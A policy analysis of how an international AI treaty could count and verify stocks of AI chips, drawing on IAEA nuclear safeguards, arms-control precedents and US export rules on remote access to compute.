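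Country B would do better with TPP but might still object that specifications overstate its chips' performance. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei's chips run on software that often malfunctions, particularly in large clusters, and that Chinese developers train their models overwhelmingly on American hardware. Country B could reasonably ask for its chips to count for less. Country A could reply that software improves, and that Country B's own engineers would run any test meant to show how badly the chips perform.

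The two countries would also disagree about which number format to use. Neither Huawei's chips nor the H100 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but the B300 can, so if Country A later bought B300s, Country B would want the agreement to measure speed at 4 bits. Country A would object that hardly anyone trains large models that way yet.

A cap on memory bandwidth would be hardest on Country B. Country B could argue that an agreement against large training runs should measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. This seems the better argument if the agreement covers only training. If the parties also fear millions of copies of a trained model working at once, they would need a unit that reflects inference.

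Epoch AI introduced such a unit in November 2026. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's inference capacity, measured in this unit, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request has a long stored context of 262,000 tokens (word fragments) and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this basis Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold in large server racks, counts as eight H200s, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But when Epoch AI checked the result against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted rate. Negotiators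 who adopted a unit like this would have to agree on a typical workload as well as a formula, and that workload would change as people used AI differently.

Counting chips by power draw would favour whoever has the most efficient ones. An H20 can draw up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so an H20 would count as 0.57 of an H100, almost four times as much as it would by speed. A state that could not buy the latest chips would use up more of its allowance for the same work.

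### Which chips belong in the ledger

A ledger needs a minimum performance, or it would have to include every laptop. Using the existing US threshold of 4,800 TPP would exclude the H20, even though about 2,500 H20s can do as much arithmetic as the 370 H100s that could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. Manufacturers can also design chips to fall just below a minimum, as Nvidia did with the H20 to stay under the US export limits.

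Some existing chips are too close to 4,800 to classify with confidence. The 910B comes in variants that perform 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP between 4,480 and 6,400. Published figures for the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, imply a TPP of about 4,100 to 5,500. A lower floor, perhaps 2,000, would clearly cover both, but someone would have to find and record more old and cheap chips.

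A similar choice is whether to count gaming cards. Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals, although some AI developers use them. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude them, and leave open whether they could be used to break an agreement. Close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data-centre products, so leaving out gaming cards would probably miss only a small part of the world's computing speed. Including them would mean registering cards in millions of homes. A compromise would be to count gaming cards only when an owner has more than a set number in one place.

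Excluding the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would be a much larger omission. Amazon had probably deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. About 1.5 of them match an H100, so this is roughly 1.3 to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than double Huawei's output over the previous two years on Epoch AI's central estimates. These chips are harder to trace through sales records because the designer is usually also the owner. You and colleagues had to estimate Amazon's stock largely from the size of its data centres.

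Older Amazon chips would test whether the parties apply the same rule to both sides. The first Trainium has about a quarter of the computing power of Trainium2, or 0.17 of an H100, which is barely more than an H20. If the United States wants China's H20s in the ledger, it will have difficulty excluding Amazon's old chips.

A state could also store dies and high-bandwidth memory separately and truthfully declare no chips, because a die cannot work as an AI chip until a packaging plant has joined it to stacks of that memory. Huawei relied on imported dies and memory until export controls tightened, so such stocks exist. An H100 needs one die and five memory stacks, so a state with 100,000 dies and 400,000 stacks could make 80,000 H100s. The other 20,000 dies would be useless until the state found more memory. The simplest solution is to record dies and stacks on separate lines, report how many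 chips they could make, and leave them out of the main total until a plant assembles them.

Chips in storage should count in full under a stock limit. Otherwise a state could unplug servers before the counting date and reconnect them afterwards. Epoch AI likewise counts chips once they are delivered, installed or not. But it does not subtract retired chips, and a treaty ledger would have to.

### Recording models first and converting later

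States can start counting chips before they agree on a unit. They could declare how many chips of each model and variant they hold, and convert the numbers afterwards with a table of weights, as Epoch AI does with its sales data. If the parties later decided that the 910C should count as 0.76 of an H100 instead of 0.79, they could change one line of the table without recounting any chips. Inspectors would also find it easier to check "40,000 Ascend 910C" against what is in a building than "31,600 H100-equivalents", which could be almost any mixture of chips. The declaration has to name the exact variant, since the fastest 910B is over 40% faster than the slowest.

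The parties would have to revise the table from time to time. The United States once controlled computer exports with a measure called composite theoretical performance, but by 2006 four government departments had concluded that it could no longer keep up with changes in computer design. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a Federal Register notice, explains that the old formula rated systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors as equal to specialised supercomputers. The United States could replace the formula on its own authority, but under a treaty the states that would lose from a new formula would have to agree to it.

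A revision can also put a state in violation immediately, even if it has acquired no new chips. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and Country B complies with its 94,000. The parties then decide that inference matters as much as training and set each weight to the average of speed and memory bandwidth. The H20 rises from 0.15 to 0.67 and the 910C from 0.79 to 0.87. Country B now holds 154,000 H100-equivalents, 54,000 over the limit. Country A stays at 100,000 because the H100 is the reference and counts as one.

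Raising the cap to 154,000 would restore Country B's compliance, but it would also let Country A add 54,000 H100s. The parties could instead give Country B a few years to reduce its stock, but Country B would be openly over the limit in the meantime. Or they could apply the new weights only to chips that enter the ledger after the revision. Two identical H20s would then count differently depending on when they were entered, and Country B would have a reason to keep broken H20s in the ledger, since a replacement would use more than four times as much of its allowance.

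## Setting how many missing chips the agreement can tolerate

Even with an agreed unit, a ledger of a million or more chips will rarely balance exactly. In the earlier example, a state's records showed 1,230,000 chips and inspectors found 1,500 fewer. The other parties' concern should depend on what someone could do with 1,500 chips, and how quickly. The parties should set the tolerance before the first count, because afterwards the state with the gap will argue for a generous one and its rival for a strict one.

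The IAEA dealt with the same problem for uranium and plutonium by setting an amount, a deadline and a probability, which it uses to plan inspections.

### The IAEA's goals

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Both figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing.

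The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
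| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes the state has already built every facility it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and assembled and tested the rest of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) checks the shortest figure against history, estimating that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

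According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), inspectors plan their samples to have either a 90% ("high") or a 20% ("low") chance of detecting a loss of a given size, depending on the situation. They accept a false alarm rate of at most 5%. If a discrepancy reaches one significant quantity, the agency treats it as a possible sign of diversion.

According to Cochran, an advisory group of technical experts proposed numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines.

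### The dispute over eight kilograms

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the IAEA's quantities were far too high. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. By their calculation, the same design with 3 kg would have produced about 1,000 tons. They also reported that the United States had tested a bomb of about that force in 1951 with only 1 to 2 kg. They wanted the IAEA to lower the quantities to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They added that a sensible threshold would be well below the amount in one bomb, since a state could take material from several places.

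Their example of a fuel factory shows the effect of a lower threshold. Each year about 15 kg of the plutonium that enters the factory doesn't come out, and the operator says it is stuck in the pipes and machinery. The operator can measure this residue only to within 10%. After five years the residue is 75 kg and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to the IAEA's threshold. If the threshold were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask the factory to shut down and clean out its equipment.

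Cochran and Paine reprinted the replies to an earlier version of their report. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department wrote that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the quantities, considering the cost of safeguards and the availability of weapons technology, and had never found sufficient reason to change them. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting a loss of any size, even one below the threshold. An IAEA spokesman acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that the quantities were too high, but said that its member states set them. He estimated that lowering them could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections.

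Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos, objected for a different reason. He agreed that skilled designers could manage with less plutonium, but he thought it unclear whether terrorists could, and he considered it a mistake to announce a lower standard. His argument is a weak defence of the IAEA's figure, because safeguards exist mainly to catch governments, which can hire skilled designers.

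The critics appear to be right about the physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary still gives 8 kg. Moore explains that the IAEA has not halved its figure because it would then have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money.

Cochran also objects that the one-month detection goal for plutonium metal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to make bomb parts, so a state could finish before inspectors noticed. Even a month would not be enough time for the agency's staff to report to its board, and for the board to alert the Security Council, before the state had a weapon. Inspectors also visit less often than the goals require, because of limited resources and resistance from member states.

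### Calculating a significant quantity of chips

For chips, the equivalent is the smallest number for which the parties cannot rule out a forbidden result within a set time. They first choose the forbidden result, such as a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the time within which inspectors must catch a violation, say 90 days. They then calculate how many chips could do that much computation in that time.

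At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and 35% utilisation, an H100 completes about 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs about 3,700 chips for that period. The table shows the same calculation for the other limits on training runs in existing proposals, and compares the results with a national stock of two million H100s.

| Limit on training runs (operations) | Significant quantity for 90 days | Significant quantity for one year | 90-day quantity as a share of the stock | Significant quantities (90-day) in a 1% error |
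|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 370 | 91 | 0.02% | 54 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,700 | 910 | 0.18% | 5.4 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 370,000 | 91,000 | 18% | 0.05 |

The two time columns differ because a state can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer, for as long as the chips work. With stolen plutonium this is impossible, because waiting does not turn 4 kg into 8 kg. A state with 500 undeclared H100s would have far too few to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, but it could perform them in about 22 months. Inspectors therefore have to carry small discrepancies forward from year to year and estimate how much computation the missing chips could have done since they disappeared.

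Cochran's complaint about diplomacy also applies to the choice of time. Suppose inspectors check every 90 days and governments need another 60 days to agree on a response. A violator who starts just after an inspection then has 150 days, and the significant quantity for 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls from 3,700 to 2,200. Allowing time to respond is at least as important for AI as for bombs, because seizing the chips after training would not undo it, and the owner can copy the finished model and hide it anywhere.

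The assumed efficiency is also open to argument, as the amount of plutonium in a bomb was. Under the more demanding assumptions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the quantities would fall to about 130 chips for 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 1,300 for 10<sup>25</sup>. The IAEA's wording, "cannot be excluded", supports these lower figures, though a state worried about intrusive inspections would argue for the higher ones.

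### What this means for the choice of limit

If a state cannot account for 1% of two million chips, 20,000 are missing. Under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, that hardly matters, because 20,000 H100s would need about four and a half years to reach it. They would reach a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> in 17 days and a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in 40 hours. The 1,500 missing chips in the earlier example amount to less than half a percent of a significant quantity under the highest limit, but four significant quantities under the lowest.

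Large nuclear plants create the same difficulty. Cochran estimates that plants extracting plutonium from used fuel usually have accounting gaps of 0.5 to 1% of the plutonium they handle. At a pilot plant, that is at most one significant quantity a year. A commercial plant can be ten times larger, so its operator could divert a significant quantity in about a month without it showing up in the accounts. Similarly, a percentage error that would be harmless in a country with 10,000 chips would be serious in the United States or China.

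The current gap in public knowledge is much larger. Epoch AI had not identified the owners of 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to an H100, a million chips would amount to about 270 significant quantities under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> and fewer than three under 10<sup>27</sup>.

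Negotiators can also work backwards from the quality of the ledger to the lowest limit it can support. If they believe inspectors can account for all but 0.5% of two million chips, up to 10,000 could be missing. In 90 days those chips could perform 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so chip accounting alone could not verify any limit below that. If the parties want to rule out a run lasting a full year, the lowest limit rises to about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

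A limit below that level may still be useful because, as the IAEA's safeguards chief argued about plutonium, inspectors have some chance of detecting smaller losses. Suppose they check enough randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of noticing that 3,700 are missing. The same check would have about a 68% chance of noticing half that number missing and a 21% chance of noticing 370. That last chance might deter a state that fears exposure, but not one willing to accept a one-in-five risk of being caught.

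The tolerance also has to apply to the whole country. The IAEA sets its inspection goals for each facility, but a state could take chips from many facilities. If it had 50 data centres and each could lose 3,700 chips without consequence, it could collect 185,000. A national tolerance of 3,700, split evenly, would leave 74 chips per site, or about nine eight-chip servers. Small, unrelated recording errors at many sites could easily exceed that, so inspectors would have to judge the national total as well as each site.

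Some training limits are too low for any chip ledger to enforce. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which 37 H100s could reach in 90 days. But on the draft's own assumptions about efficiency, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep outside monitored sites would reach it in about ten weeks. Someone could break the rule with chips they were allowed to own, and counting chips would not reveal the violation. The parties would have to rely on whistleblowers or intelligence to enforce the rule, or lower the 16-chip allowance.

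### Why the quantity shrinks

As algorithms improve, parties that want to keep a given capability out of reach have to keep lowering the limit, which also lowers the significant quantity. Baker recommends updating any threshold this way so that it continues to cover high-risk development.

The significant quantity would fall at an uncertain rate. Scher and colleagues assume it falls threefold each year, based on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues from historical trends. At that rate, a significant quantity of 3,700 chips would be 1,200 after one year, 410 after two and 140 after three. After three years it would be 460 at a twofold rate and about 30 at a fivefold rate. Even a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> helps only temporarily, because at a threefold rate its significant quantity would fall from 370,000 chips to 14,000 in three years and 1,500 in five.

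Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold on its own, about two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance would reduce 3,700 chips to about 510, and Scher and colleagues caution that it might come with little warning. A state that made such a discovery in secret would know that the official tolerance was out of date, while the inspecting body would not.

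Faster chips reduce the number further if the tolerance is a plain count. For example, about 1,600 of Google's TPUv7s could do the work of 3,700 H100s. If inspectors still tolerated 3,700 missing chips after a country switched to TPUv7s, the country could finish the run in 39 days instead of 90. Stating the tolerance in H100-equivalents avoids this, provided the parties keep the conversion table up to date.

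The IAEA's record suggests that such a number would be hard to revise often. Its safeguards chief wrote in 1994 that the significant quantities came from analyses more than 25 years old, and they have not changed since. The amount of plutonium in a bomb is roughly constant, but a chip tolerance based on capability might need to fall by two-thirds every year, and each cut would make inspection more expensive. If inspection effort grew in inverse proportion to the tolerance, as Moore expects for plutonium, it would be 27 times greater after three years of such cuts.

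To avoid a yearly political fight, the agreement could cut the tolerance by two-thirds each year unless the parties jointly decided otherwise. A state that blocked every revision would then be left with the stricter figure. The parties could also base each figure on the conditions expected at the end of the period it covers. With revisions every two years and an initial limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, they would start at 410 chips instead of 3,700. To react to jumps in efficiency, the inspecting body would need authority to propose an emergency cut and a way to tell when one was needed. It could retrain small models each year and measure how much computation a fixed level of performance required. If the agreement also restricted research, however, fewer new methods would be published, and the measurements would be a weaker guide to what a secret laboratory could do.

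At some point, revising the limit on missing chips stops helping. Scher and colleagues expect that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Whether one training run is the right measure

All these figures are based on the assumption that a covert project needs only enough chips for one successful run. A critic could reply that this assumption is far too strict, because developers also use chips for many experiments on smaller models and for large runs that they abandon. If a project needed ten times the computation of its final run, breaking a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> within 90 days would take 3,700 chips instead of 370. The parties could then tolerate ten times as many missing chips.

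The factor of ten is an illustration, and the right figure would depend on the project. A state trying to surpass every existing model would have to experiment a great deal. A state aiming for 10<sup>24</sup> operations could follow methods others have tested on openly available models such as gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The reply is therefore weakest for the low limits, where inspectors would most want a larger tolerance.

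A covert project could also do much of its research openly, because the draft treaty would let it test ideas in runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations without approval. If the state had finished its experiments before the agreement began, it would need hidden chips only for the final run. The IAEA similarly assumes that a state has already prepared everything except the nuclear material.

The reply is also weaker against a patient state, which could do all the work on 370 chips, experiments included, in about two and a half years. The best argument for the reply is that inspectors would have ten quarterly opportunities to catch the state in that time. If each check had only a 20% chance of success, the IAEA's "low" level, the chance that at least one would succeed is 89%. But this calculation assumes that each check is an independent chance to find the missing chips. If the chips are in a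 warehouse that no inspector knows about, ten visits to the declared sites are no more likely to find them than one.

A moderate allowance for waste still seems justified, since the IAEA's quantities include unavoidable losses. If one chip in ten failed and a third of the work had to be repeated, 370 chips would become about 550. A tenfold allowance would be harder to defend, because it would let a state that had done its research elsewhere hide enough chips to finish the forbidden run in nine days.

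## Deciding which country's account a chip belongs to

A national cap, or a national tolerance for missing chips, is meaningful only if the parties agree which country each chip counts toward. This is usually obvious, as with a chip in Texas that an American company owns, runs and uses. But a developer can rent thousands of chips on another continent and use them over the internet, and the chips' owner, the building's operator and the customer may come from three different countries.

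A ledger could assign a chip to the country where it is located or to the country where its owner, operator or remote user is based.

### One data centre under four rules

Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 H100s in Malaysia. It pays a Singaporean company to run the data centre and rents the whole cluster to a developer in Beijing. Suppose also that the United States has 1,000,000 H100s on its own soil and China has 200,000 on its own, all owned, run and used domestically.

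| A chip counts where | Who gets the 100,000 chips | US total | Chinese total | US total divided by Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it stands | Malaysia | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5.0 |
| its owner is based | United States | 1,100,000 | 200,000 | 5.5 |
| its operator is based | Singapore | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5.0 |
| its remote user is based | China | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 3.3 |

If China had accepted a cap of 250,000 chips, it would be 50,000 over the cap when chips are counted by the user's country and well under it otherwise.

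Counting chips by location suits inspectors best, because they can match a serial number to a building and the host government has the authority to let them in. But the Beijing developer could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the Malaysian cluster in just over three days, and nothing would appear in China's account.

Counting chips by owner leaves out whoever rents them, and it requires purchase contracts and company registers that trace ownership to the ultimate parent company. Ownership can change without anyone touching the hardware, for example when a company sells its servers to an investment fund and leases them back.

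An operator rule has a similar weakness, since a new management contract could move 100,000 chips to another country's account overnight. The term "operator" is also hard to define. Customers who rent whole servers often install their own software and manage the machines themselves, so the Beijing developer might qualify. The operator's login and billing records are still important evidence of who used the chips.

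Only the user rule captures rented computing power, but it depends on records that change by the hour. If the developer rents the cluster for the first ten days of June and a Japanese bank rents it for the other twenty, an inventory taken on 30 June would assign every chip to Japan. By then, the developer would already have performed about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Counting chip-hours is more accurate. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 8 million H100-hours however the developer spreads them out, and ten days on this cluster provide 24 million. A developer could also rent through a reseller, so inspectors would also need the reseller's customer records, which companies regard as trade secrets.

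The best rule depends on what the parties fear. If they fear breakout, location is the better guide, because a government can seize the chips on its own soil. If a Beijing developer rents chips outside China from an American owner, the owner could cut off access in minutes, and China could do little about it. If the parties fear a secret training run, they need to know who is using the chips, since a developer who has finished a model can copy it home and no longer needs them.

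### How older agreements decided

IAEA accounts of nuclear material are national and depend mainly on location. The standard safeguards agreement covers material on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, but in practice a country's account lists the material located there, whoever owns it. When material crosses a border, the exporting and importing countries both report it, and the agency matches the two reports. The two countries agree beforehand when responsibility will pass, which must happen by the time the material arrives, so one of them is always responsible for the shipment. Countries it only passes through take on no responsibility.

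The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required certain approved cloud companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to CustomsMobile. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule also set limits on chips for individual countries. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

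Nuclear material, like chips, can be in one country and belong to another. At the end of 2023, Japan owned roughly 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, but less than 9 tonnes of it was in Japan. The rest was in Britain and France, which had extracted it from Japan's used reactor fuel. Under voluntary guidelines from 1997, nine countries agreed to publish how much civilian plutonium is in their territory, how much of that has foreign owners, and how much of their own is abroad. A chip ledger could also record both where chips are and who owns them.

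Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community, keeps regional accounts. Plant operators report to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors and passes the accounts to the IAEA. The Euratom treaty makes the community the formal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium, while the companies that hold the material keep the right to use it. With a similar arrangement for chips, EU members could share one cap, and moving servers from Frankfurt to Dublin would not change the EU's balance. But other parties would have to trust a regional authority that answers to the states it checks. For nuclear material, the IAEA sends its own inspectors in addition to Euratom's.

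The closest precedent for the Malaysian cluster is how European arms control treated tanks stationed abroad. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, so an American tank in Germany counted towards NATO's total. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the members negotiated a revision, signed in 1999, that gave each country two ceilings. A national ceiling would limit a country's own equipment anywhere in the area, and a territorial ceiling would limit all equipment on its soil, including that of foreign forces. An American tank in Germany would count against the American national ceiling and the German territorial one.

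The revision never took effect. NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova without those countries' consent, and Russia left the original treaty in 2023. The two ceilings are therefore detailed but untested. A chip account would also be more complicated because chips, unlike tanks, are rented out by the hour.

### Rented computing power in US law

The United States has had to settle the same question for its export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the chips were going. Crowell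 & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Companies generally understood this as a rule about buyers. A Chinese company could not buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, but someone else could buy them and rent them to it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. In ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. These are his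 spoken estimates, but they suggest that the hypothetical cluster is realistic.

In January 2026 the US government began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must list any intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The exporter gets the names from the buyer or others who know them, and the buyer must explain how it screens customers. Because the list covers intended users at the time of the application, it would not include a customer who signed up a month later. The rule also limits exports to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. This limit counts chips by location, so an H200 that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia does not count toward it.

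BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule issued in November 2026 (RIN 0694-AK50), targets rented chips directly. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power "to or for" a company headquartered in China, Macau or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation, they would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about six weeks.

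The threshold applies to a single site or to linked sites that share work. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train models for a restricted company, so a firm in Australia could not simply rent the chips on Beijing's behalf. A data centre that takes on a restricted customer after the chips arrive needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get one.

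Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers, to show that they did not know of a forbidden use. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

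The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. To use the exemption, a company must file monthly reports that list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the chip model and the quantity. The American owner in the example would therefore give its government most of the data needed to account for chips by location and owner. Malaysia may soon collect similar data itself. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

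Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes the November rule as closing the loophole through which Chinese developers rented American computing power in overseas data centres, but BIS will decide each licence application case by case, so the loophole stays closed only while Washington refuses the licences. The threshold may also leave a gap, since a developer that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would apparently need no licence for its 7,000 chips. It could not easily combine them to train one large model, but each site could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under seven weeks. The rule could not serve as a user account without further reports, because it does not give BIS a running total of what each Chinese company rents.

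The dispute over the words "for an entity" should also concern treaty drafters, because if one government's lawyers could disagree about them for three years, rival governments could too. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered rented computing power, which National Law Review expects to surprise many companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked them.

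Nvidia has tried a cruder test. In November 2026 it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under this test, Chinese developers could still rent 49,000 chips at the Malaysian site, about thirteen times the significant quantity for a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

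### How much the choice changes the ratio

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, so it counts the American side by location and the Chinese side by user. This is a sensible way to assess how far export controls hold China back. But it would be a lopsided basis for a treaty ratio, because a chip in Virginia rented to a company in Beijing would count on both sides.

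Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington let Chinese developers rent through the large American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027. By 2030 it would fall to 5 or 3, depending on how quickly Chinese chip production grows. If Washington instead enforced the remote-access rule, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the ratio in 2027 would be 12 rather than 6.

If the American total is the same either way, a doubled ratio means Chinese firms would lose about half their computing power. However, the estimate combines three channels, and the attribution rule affects only one of them, chips rented abroad. Smuggled chips and licensed H200s in China would count as Chinese by location too, provided someone declared or found them.

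In the earlier example, the same hardware gives a ratio of 5.5 when counted by owner and 3.3 when counted by user. Under a cap, China would prefer to count by location or owner, which would exclude the chips it rents. The United States would want to count by user, though its cloud companies might object if that discouraged Chinese customers. Malaysia would resist a cap by location, since foreign customers could use up its entire allowance, leaving none for its own companies.

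### Two entries for each chip

The parties could keep two accounts instead of assigning each chip to one country. A host account would list chips by location, and a use account would list chip-hours by the country of the company that ordered the work. If Chinese companies rented 100,000 H100s in Malaysia continuously for a 30-day month, Malaysia's host account would gain 100,000 H100s and China's use account would gain 72 million H100-hours. Limits on chip stocks would apply to the host account, and limits on training would apply to the use account.

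Paired reports, as in the IAEA system, would help inspectors check the use account. Suppose the United States reports that its cloud company rented out 72 million hours to Chinese customers in Malaysia, while China reports only 60 million. The missing 12 million hours are enough for about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors would know which data centre's records to examine. The check works best when the reports come from rivals, because allies could agree to file the same false figure.

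With two accounts, the parties would have to avoid counting the same chips twice. A world total must come from the host accounts alone, since adding the use accounts would count each rented chip again. Subletting creates the same problem within the use accounts. If the Beijing developer sublets a fifth of the cluster to a Thai company, the operator reports 72 million hours for China and the developer reports 14.4 million for Thailand. Unless China subtracts the sublet hours, the accounts show 86.4 million hours of use, which is more than 100,000 chips can provide in 30 days. Inspectors can therefore check reported use against the maximum hours that the chips in the host account could provide.

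The parties also have to decide who counts as the last user. If the developer runs a chatbot in Malaysia for people in Brazil, the hours should probably stay with the developer, because it controls the model. Otherwise the use account would have to record the nationality of everyone who used the chatbot.

If Malaysia had not joined the agreement, it would have no duty to report the chips or admit inspectors. The parties could make joining a condition of buying chips, as Belfield proposed, or keep each exported chip in the exporter's account until the receiving state accepts responsibility for it. Under the second approach, the United States would have a strong reason to press Malaysia to join, because the 100,000 chips would stay in its own account, but it would also be answerable for chips it could not inspect without Malaysia's permission. Neither approach would help with chips that a non-member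 made itself or bought from another non-member.

Joint ventures complicate the ownership records. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster belongs to a company registered in Singapore and owned 40% by an American firm, 35% by a Chinese firm and 25% by a Malaysian state fund. No partner has a majority, so a test based on the company's headquarters would assign all the chips to Singapore. Dividing them by shareholding would give China 35,000, but the partners could agree to let the Chinese firm use all 100,000 the next day.

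The use account avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whose work ran on the chips. But if the American and Chinese partners train a model together and each takes a copy, counting half the hours toward each country's account would understate what each gained. The parties could count the full run in both accounts, though the accounts would then add up to more hours than the chips ran.

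## Making the first declaration and checking that it is complete

Once the parties have agreed whose account each chip belongs to, every state must declare its opening balance. Any omission from this baseline carries over into every later account, because inspectors compare each new count with the stock the state first declared. The IAEA requires a state's first report within 30 days after the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues would allow 120 days for AI chips and then require an updated register at least every 90 days.

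### What the declaration contains

The draft's register lists each covered cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers or other unique identifiers, and the interconnects that link the chips. The interconnects matter because two groups of 10 H100s in different buildings are each below the 16-chip limit, but a fast enough link makes them a single cluster of 20.

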